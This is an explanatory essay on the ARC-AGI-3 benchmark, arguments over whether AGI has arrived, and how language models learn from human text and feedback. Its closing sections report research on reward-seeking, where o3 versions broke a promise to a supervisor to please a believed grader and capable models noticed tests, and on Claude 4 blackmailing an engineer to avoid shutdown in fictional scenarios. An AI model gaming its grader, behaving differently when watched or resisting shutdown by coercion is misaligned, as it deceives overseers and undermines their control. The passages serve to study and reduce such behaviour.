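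ARC-AGI-3 is the newest test in the series based on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the series. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the test, which consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, for example, the player has to find out which figures are dangerous and what counts as winning.

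The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes and movement, and the notion that some things act with a purpose. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation has published 25 games and keeps the other 110 private. These are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should be of limited help.

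A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the model takes, the score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20. The ratio is one half, and squaring it gives a score of 25 percent. A model that takes 100 actions gets 1 percent. Without the square, the first model would get 50 percent, which the designers thought too generous for such an inefficient player. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this a penalty on exploration, because every action used to find out how the game works lowers the score. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

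Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. If a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it earns 1 + 2 + 3 points for the first three levels and a quarter of the 4 points for the fourth, for a total of 7 out of 15, or 47 percent. A model that beats the baseline on a level gets a limited bonus, but its score for a game can't exceed 100 percent. The final score is the average over all the games.

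### Which human sets the baseline

The foundation recruited nearly 500 members of the public for sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt. The baseline for a level was at first the second-best player, but the foundation later replaced this with the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says it did so because, in at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest route before a player could know it. A lucky player could therefore set a target that others could not reliably reach through good reasoning. Switching to the median raised the scores of people and machines by about half a percentage point.

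The new baseline is still more demanding than the word "median" suggests, because it counts only people who completed the level. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two people completed each one. ARC Prize published results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all 25, people completed a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent.

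A typical first-time player would therefore score well below 100 percent. The foundation's March 2026 comparison of people at 100 percent with AI below 1 percent exaggerated the gap between a model and an ordinary person, though the gap was still very large. A model that scores 100 percent has done better than most of the people who took the test.

The sample is also limited because everyone attended the same centre in one city, and the foundation did not try to match the wider population, although Burnell and colleagues recommend doing so. People also see a coloured picture, while a model may receive the grid as numbers. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* states that perception, not planning, governs results on the test. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence against this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game but 97.1 percent once researchers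 gave it a hand-built strategy, so it must have been able to read the grid. On another game, which only 2 out of 14 people finished, it scored zero with or without the strategy.

A deeper objection is that the score counts only the actions a player takes in the game, whereas Chollet's definition discounts skill that comes from practice. A model may have trained on a vast number of similar puzzles. According to the report, this probably happened with the two earlier ARC tests. When testers gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, its reasoning used the colours that the test assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. Private games reduce this advantage but do not remove it, and nobody has adjusted a model's score for its training.

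### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the private games, 0.5 percent. Scores then rose quickly, and a dispute grew over what harness the test should use. A harness, or scaffolding, determines what tools a model has and what it remembers between moves. Chollet thought that a true AGI should not need special help with a new task, since ordinary people do not. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the official leaderboard therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no custom software.

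By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). When OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of cutting it off, Sol scored 38.3 percent.

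That figure may not be comparable with the official ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give Sol's earlier scores as 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on private ones. Only the public score is about a third of 38.3, so OpenAI probably tripled its score on the public games, which are easier. Chollet nevertheless accepted the main point, telling critics that general settings available to every customer were fair but software built for the benchmark was not. Zeng and colleagues' harness shows why he drew the line there. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them, and models using it scored 99 percent on the public games with no change to their weights. But developers can study those games in advance, and Zeng and colleagues reran the weakest games with a second model and kept the better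 result.

Where it can, the foundation now publishes two results for each model. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and can summarise a long game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for that model, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores for its successors and rivals.

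| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent by any accepted route. For GPT-6 Astra, memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort, including none. Its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard setup, but with the adapter it scored at least 96.7 percent at every level.

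The figure with the adapter is better for comparing models with people, because the human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The figure from the standard setup is better for comparing models with one another, since every company's model gets the same interface. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to succeed in the standard setup. Neither setup tests memory that lasts from one day to the next, on which GPT-5 scored zero in *A Definition of AGI*.

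With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept precise notes in its own shorthand, recording its position, what it was carrying and the order of its next moves. The foundation had wrongly expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. Astra was still expensive. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 private games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

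Much cheaper systems can also do well if people design them for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that ran an open model on a single chip with no internet connection. It scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using agents that keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. The competition used different hidden games, so this score doesn't justify ranking the system above GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup. But it does show that a high score can reflect a lot of human engineering.

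ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change but did not call the model AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Chollet had argued in March that any true AGI would solve ARC-AGI-3, but a system could solve it and still fail elsewhere. When the foundation announced its human results that spring, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Less than a year later, the dataset can no longer serve as evidence that AGI has not arrived.

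### The argument from behaviour

Some researchers thought AGI had arrived well before Astra. In February 2026, *Nature* published an essay by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, subtitled "The evidence is clear". The four writers, who come from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, ask whether a system has breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). According to a University of California article by Johnson, they think general intelligence need not be perfect, cover every possible task, work like a brain or surpass people, because no individual person meets all these conditions either.

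Chen and colleagues then argue that people can't look inside one another's heads, so they infer intelligence from what others say and how they solve problems, and grow more confident as the evidence accumulates. They sort this evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in one experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time. The next is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. They conclude that language models had already reached the first two levels, and that it would be a double standard to deny that they have general intelligence when people readily accept that other people have it.

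This is an inference to the best explanation, in which someone accepts the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that such an inference must use all the available evidence, including how the behaviour came about. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but not in a shop full of careful imitations. Maudlin also recalls an old counterexample to the Turing test, a table of stored answers big enough to produce a perfect conversation, which nobody would call intelligent. Knowing that another speaker is a human with an ordinary brain is therefore relevant information, not a prejudice.

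Maudlin is right that the same words can be stronger evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. But his objection is somewhat weaker when the tasks are new. People who build a table of answers cannot include answers to a game they have never seen, so private games are more informative than conversation. This kind of evidence was against Chen and colleagues when they published their essay in February. A month later, the leading models scored below 1 percent on games that many untrained people could finish. Astra's results in September supported the essay's case much better than any evidence available when it was published.

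In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Scientists do not fully understand how the mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text. Vannacci holds that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without invoking intelligence. To establish AGI, someone would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism could not account for. This standard has the odd consequence that people would fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. Knowing that a model predicts text also does not explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of the essay's four writers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

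*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of a second reply in *Nature*. They argue that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions and that developers increasingly train models for them. Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. A test that recorded only the ratings would have missed this difference, which could matter a great deal to anyone relying on a model's advice.

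Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning and had solved only isolated mathematical problems, some of them more obscure than difficult. This part of their case is out of date, since AI has now produced proofs of far more famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Their claim that models remain unreliable outside test conditions does not depend on those examples.

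Other criticisms concern the definition. Chen and colleagues start by defining AGI as AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, but they dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that their own definition uses humans as the standard. They similarly answer the complaint that models need far too much data by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. But anyone who defines intelligence as efficient learning would call the faster learner more intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticises the essay for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they meant the same thing.

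### The claims of September 2026

Brockman and Huang based their announcements on a much better model. Brockman was fairly cautious at first, saying that people might look back on this period as the time when somebody created AGI, but then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argued that the company had based its talk of an AGI era on the 99.9 percent score, when the same model got 62.7 percent with the benchmark's own software. This gap is weak evidence against the claim, because a product can keep its reasoning between steps, as a person can. The limits of the games are a stronger reason for doubt, and they apply to both scores.

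Neither man gave a definition, so the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The proposals include Turing's game, a robot that enrols as a student, Nilsson's employment test, and ten tasks from the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The comparison has many gaps. For Turing's game, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the other proposals.

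The available results are uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. This looks like another jagged profile, but the percentages cannot confirm it without human baselines. A score of 41.4 percent might be worse than a typical office worker's or better than an expert's.

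The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of these claims, but a stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. Generality is a property of a single system. If a company has one model that proves theorems and another that books flights, that doesn't show that either model can do both.

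Marcus had a mixed reaction to the release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed the model's ability to build symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he had advocated for years, but said the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Its successor has also had a mixed reception. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both its perfect score and users' complaints about its failures.

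### Disputes about facts and about the threshold

If both sides would still disagree about whether AGI exists after accepting the same measurements, they are arguing about the threshold for AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach disagree about whether current systems are general, although both know roughly how much text a model reads in training and that it can write a poem and a program. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that the language models of the time had achieved generality despite their flaws, just as ENIAC, the computer of 1945, was already general-purpose although later machines were far faster. Bach argues that current systems are not general, because they are so large and have to read so much. Astra's score need not change either view, because Agüera y Arcas did not require human-level efficiency, and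 Bach's objection to the amount of training data still applies when a model needs few moves in a game.

Goertzel's remark that the human level is arbitrary suggests that this kind of dispute has no correct answer. Chen and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think clear cases still exist. A person is generally intelligent, and a pocket calculator is not. A model with a jagged profile is hard to classify because it resembles neither. It can prove theorems that very few people could, yet fail to retain what a colleague explained the day before.

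Marcus and Brockman disagree partly about facts. Researchers could give Astra the ten tasks, or put it in an office for six months, and see whether it copes with unexpected problems and keeps what it learns. They could also measure how its performance falls as tasks become less like its training data. The reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues also contains factual claims, and the news experiment shows how to test one of them. But good performance could never answer Vannacci's objection as long as engineers understood the mechanism.

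People can decide how to supervise these systems without settling the threshold for AGI, but they need to know where people are still the better judges. A profile with a separate human baseline for each ability would help show this, unlike a single total score or a declaration that AGI has arrived.

### Forecasts and the definitions behind them

A forecast of AGI is of little use unless it defines AGI. The Decoder reported that Legg, in a 2025 podcast, saw a 50 percent chance by 2028 of what he calls minimal AGI, a system that matches most people across typical cognitive tasks. No score on ARC-AGI-3 could confirm that a system had reached that threshold, but a DeepMind-style profile above the human median in all ten faculties would be good evidence.

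Hassabis, Legg and Manyika predicted in September 2026 that the remaining gaps would close soon, but closing most of them would not meet Hassabis's stricter definition. A machine could meet Legg's minimal standard in 2028, but Hassabis would not call it AGI if it could not produce a new scientific theory. ARC-AGI-4 may offer some evidence about this ability. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch the test in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a player to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

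## What AI learns from human writing and human judgement

People who call human cognition the foundation of AI may mean different things by it. They may mean that AI systems began from records people made, or that no system can go beyond those records. They may also mean that developers will always have to collect new human writing and judgement, or that a system trained on human thought thinks as people do.

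None of these claims follows from another. For example, a chess player may learn everything from a teacher at first, then beat the teacher, stop taking lessons and think about the game in a completely different way. Whether human records set a limit depends mostly on what systems can learn without human examples. The other three claims depend on what systems take from people, mainly writing and judgements about the systems' answers.

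### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to mark the model's work. The training program then calculates a loss, which measures how badly the prediction went:

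$$L = -\ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the model was certain of the right word, the loss is 0, and the loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of words.

Researchers often convert the average loss into perplexity by raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of the loss. OpenAI's leaders have also suggested perplexity as a yardstick for limits on AI. A loss of 1.39 on one word gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. If the model then gave the following word a probability of 1, the average loss over the two words would be 0.69 and the perplexity would be 2. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping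 octopuses and stochastic parrots*, write the formula with 2 in place of $e$. This gives the same perplexity if the loss is also calculated with base-2 logarithms, but raising 2 to the natural-log loss of 1.39 gives about 2.6 instead of 4.

Predicting words well can require knowledge of what the words describe. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from the online supplement to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a medical report. A patient has become confused and developed tremors, and the next sentence begins "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". Suppose the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent and "normal" 20 percent, and the next word is "normal". The loss is 1.61, whereas it would have been 0.36 if the word had been "elevated". Training then slightly strengthens the parts of the network that favoured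 "normal". The doctor who wrote the report only had to copy down a laboratory result, but the model has to predict it, and some knowledge of medicine helps with that more than a feeling for how doctors write.

Training a model to predict text also favours modelling the people who wrote it. Representing what each person in a quarrel wants, and what each wrongly believes about the other, helps a model predict the next line. A model also has to predict a weak student's mistakes to predict their homework. The loss rewards accurate prediction of what somebody wrote, even if the text is false, so pretraining by itself doesn't optimise for truth.

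Older programs predicted words without this knowledge, by counting which word had most often followed the previous two or three. After processing Jane Austen's novels, one of them produced "'You are uniformly charming!' cried he, with a smile of associating". Each short run of words is plausible, but the sentence as a whole doesn't make sense.

However, text leaves out most of the thinking that produced it. The medical report gives the ammonia level but may not mention why the doctor suspected the liver, or the two other diagnoses they considered. A published proof usually omits the failed attempts. Training favours any computation that lowers the loss, whether or not it resembles the author's thinking. The claim about origins is true of language models, though not of all AI, since the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. But it is weak evidence that the models' computation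 resembles human thought.

Gomes and Shyam note that people seem to predict upcoming words when they listen, much as models do, but models typically receive far more language than a child. Some researchers are trying to close this gap by training small models on the kind of speech children hear. These models can learn grammar efficiently, but it is still unclear whether they can match a child.

### Tradition or reasoning

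A well-known objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by their statistics without understanding them. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a parable, which Gomes and Shyam retell. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and gradually learns to predict their replies. Bender and Koller think the octopus will never know what the words mean, however good its predictions become, because it has never been to the surface and encountered what they refer to.

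Gomes and Shyam reply that people also know a lot about things they have never encountered. Most people who know that Neptune has moons have never seen them and could not describe the observations that revealed them. They rely on what others have written, and can use it as evidence for further conclusions. Human texts are closely tied to the world because people spent centuries checking them against it, and Gomes and Shyam argue that a model can acquire knowledge from them indirectly. This is a good answer to the claim that a text-only system cannot know anything about the world, but it doesn't establish how much any particular model knows, and they don't claim that it does.

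A different objection accepts that models contain a great deal of knowledge but attributes the intelligence to the people who produced it. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in the journal *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies. On this view, a language model is more like writing, print or a market than a new kind of mind, because it too lets people use what many others have learned. It would therefore make little sense to ask whether a model is smarter than the people who use it.

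Shalizi (2026) developed the view in more detail in a March talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*. Generative AI retrieves and combines information by formula. Much of human culture is formulaic too, which Shalizi considers perfectly all right, and formulas are traditions that people hand down. Shalizi concludes that generative AI is "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". The talk cites Albert Lord's study of singers who composed long epics as they performed, using stock phrases and scenes learned from other singers. A wedding speech works in much the same way, and a model can write a decent one because thousands of people have already worked out how such speeches go.

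Shalizi also quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence from intellect. Intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with that person, while intellect is a common store of knowledge and methods, such as the alphabet. The alphabet took many acts of intelligence to create, but a child can now learn to use it in a few months. If language models mechanise intellect, they could be extremely useful without having much intelligence of their own.

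By contrast, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that training on text can build general reasoning, meaning the ability to combine information about different subjects, such as objects, numbers and other people's motives, in one inference. The argument starts from the observation that AI systems with extensive training on language reason in this way, while systems without it, such as those trained only to recognise faces or play board games, do not.

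Rothschild's explanation is that language is compressed. Thirty seconds of very poor video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A sentence such as "the roll fell off the table" gives the important fact and leaves out details such as the colour of the wall and the grain of the wood. Text therefore has far fewer possible continuations than a system predicting every pixel would face, so a computer can learn which ones are likely.

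One weakness of the comparison is that language models have also had more data, money and attention than most other systems, so language may not fully explain their success. Rothschild's reply to the retrieval view is stronger. In one of his examples, a user asks what will happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. Probably no one had written about this exact situation. Even if a model could answer by repeating stored text, it would first have to work out which of billions of texts to repeat, which Rothschild points out is itself a difficult inference problem.

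The two accounts are closer than they appear, because "combining" information can cover anything from pasting two recipes together to discovering a proof. They differ more clearly about tasks for which no tradition exists, such as the games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on those games is hard to explain as retrieval. But its developers had also trained it with a great deal of reinforcement learning after it learned from text, so the score can't show that text alone was enough. The cultural-technology view seems right about where most of a model's knowledge came from, but it is much less convincing about what a current model can do with that knowledge.

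### A model trained to predict people

Psychologists have tested how closely a language model can match human behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

Binz and colleagues first rewrote every experiment as plain text. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how much each choice pays. The model received the instructions and the person's earlier choices and had to predict the next one. Training used the same loss as pretraining, but only the human choices counted towards it, not the instructions. The researchers left Llama's original weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. Training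 took about five days on a single chip.

They then compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models, each of which psychologists had designed to explain behaviour in one kind of experiment. The table gives the average loss per choice, so lower numbers are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
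| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama. Centaur also beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one. Its training data included a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still predicted people well when the spaceships were replaced with magic carpets. On the logic questions, Centaur did better than Llama, but its loss of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of only 19 percent. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, and if they kept that exam's usual five answers, giving each answer an equal 20 percent probability would have done slightly better.

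Centaur can also simulate a participant when its own choices are fed back to it as though a person had made them. In one task, some people repeat whatever choice brought a reward last time, others plan ahead, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same mixture, so it had learned more than the behaviour of an average person. Like the human participants in a study of economic games, Centaur was worse at predicting an artificial player's moves (35 percent correct) than a person's (64 percent).

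The strongest evidence for some internal resemblance comes from brain scans. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict the brain activity of 94 people doing one of the tasks. Its predictions were better than those from Llama's activity, although Centaur's training had included no brain data. This correlation shows that the model and the brain carry some of the same information, such as whether the last choice was rewarded, but they could still process that information very differently.

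*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of Centaur, describes it as a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". A theory of cognition should propose mechanisms that produce the behaviour, and Centaur provides none. The critique also argues that the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, even if no human mind had produced them. Centaur's trouble with the artificial player does not rebut this objection, because it was not trained on that player's choices. If Binz and colleagues had trained Llama on ten million choices by artificial players, they might well have obtained an excellent model of those players.

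Llama's results suggest that ordinary text already contains a lot of information about how people choose, since the model came close to the specialised models on familiar experiments without any extra training. But it needed the extra training to behave more like the participants, which would be odd if learning from human writing had already made it think like them. Centaur supports the view that a language model can learn to predict people in detail, but a prediction score cannot show whether it does so by thinking as they do.

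### How much human text is left

If developers need ever more human writing, they will eventually run short. The best-known estimate, made in 2024 by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than a million years to get through 300 trillion tokens. The researchers expected developers to be training on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued. The estimate leaves out private text such as emails and messages, which developers mostly cannot use.

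Gomes and Shyam give a formula that helps to show why this matters. Researchers found it by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results:

$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

$L$ is the loss on new text, $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. The other symbols are constants that depend on the type of model and data. If a developer makes the model bigger but keeps the data fixed, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second does not change. The loss therefore cannot fall below $(D_c/D)^{\alpha_D}$ without more text. If $\alpha_D$ were 0.1, doubling the text would lower this floor by only about 7 percent. The supply of text is limited, so developers cannot keep doubling it.

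This limit applies to how well a model of this kind predicts text, which is different from what it can do. Gomes and Shyam point out that the formula is a poor guide to results on reasoning tests. Developers can also choose data more carefully, have models write new training text, or move to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A shortage of human writing would make pretraining harder to improve, but it would support the claim of continuing need only if none of these alternatives worked.

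### Demonstrations, comparisons and written principles

A model that has only been pretrained might respond to a question with an answer, or with five more questions, as if it were continuing a list of exam questions. Developers collect human judgement in several forms and use it to make some responses more likely than others.

Suppose a user wants help turning down a wedding invitation. Someone can write a good reply, called a demonstration, and the developers can train the model to predict it word by word, as in pretraining. A demonstration gives the model a lot of information, but it takes time to write and cannot be better than what its writer can produce. Comparisons are quicker. The model writes two replies, and a person picks the better one. Many people can do this reliably even if they could not have written either reply.

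To learn from comparisons, developers train a second network, called a reward model or preference model, which gives every reply a score. A standard formula converts the scores of two replies into the probability that a person will prefer the first:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If they are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If reply A scores 1 point more than reply B, the probability is 73 percent, and a gap of 2 points raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write replies with higher scores.

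Only the gap between scores matters in this formula. Adding 5 points to every reply's score would change nothing, so no particular score means "good enough", and the better of two bad replies still wins. A comparison also doesn't show why someone preferred a reply. If they chose reply A because it was tactful, but it also happened to be longer, the reward model may learn to favour length. During training, the reward model scores large numbers of replies that no person sees, so such a mistake can spread.

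Written principles can supply the missing explanation. Anthropic has published a constitution, a document that sets out how it wants its model Claude to act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to turn this human-written document into training data, almost all of which Claude writes. Claude takes a section of the constitution and invents a situation in which a user needs advice about a difficult choice, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. It revises the situation, drafts an answer, and then rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

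### Pleasing the grader

All of these methods reward a model for doing what a judge approves of. A model can earn that reward by learning to do what its developers want, or by learning to work out what the judge is looking for and supply it. As long as the judge rewards what the developers want, both produce the same behaviour, so nobody can tell from watching the model which one it has learned.

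In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They use "grader" to mean the automated process that scores a model's outputs, as well as systems that evaluate or monitor the model later.

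They changed what a model believes about its grader to see whether its behaviour would change too. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

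A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's documents also said that leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the model was mostly doing what it believed the grader rewarded rather than what the people in charge of it wanted.

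Højmark and colleagues instilled a belief about the grader's preference by training the model on documents, which gives it nothing suspicious to react to. When the prompt states the preference directly, capable models tend to notice that they are being tested. When the researchers tried this on GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a trap and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

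The results of the promise experiment might be specific to honesty, so the researchers also tested trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use double or single quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other parties and didn't mention the grader, the balance between the two changed comparatively little across versions. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. In a separate experiment, the grader's preferences shifted the choices of an open model trained to cheat on tests by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

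These were unreleased versions without the safety training that a product would normally have, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT breaks a promise. But the finding does weaken the case for penalising bad behaviour until it stops. A model that mainly responds to what its grader rewards may learn only that this behaviour loses points in this setting. It could then score very well on tests of good behaviour and act differently when nothing indicates that it is being scored.

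### Teaching reasons

In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know why Claude 4 did this and what kind of training would stop it without merely teaching it to pass the test.

They trace the behaviour largely to pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and gave it little guidance for working as an agent with tools. They hypothesize that the model then fell back on what it had learned from human writing, treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story, and did what the AI in such a story usually does. Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which is part of their evidence. In a similar case from Shalizi's talk, researchers looking for the training texts behind a model's output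 found a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. Models evidently learn from what people have imagined about machines as well as from what people know.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do the wrong thing in similar dilemmas, but the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Filtering the examples with the company's own preference model worked even less well, probably because that model was poor at evaluating what an agent should do in such situations.

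The researchers then produced a new set of examples in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its values. The rate fell to about 3 percent, although the AI made the same choice in both sets. A larger set brought it down to about 1 percent. The advice data described earlier did equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user, rather than Claude, faces the dilemma in those conversations. When the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrites its answer to fit the constitution, the rate went back up to 19 percent.

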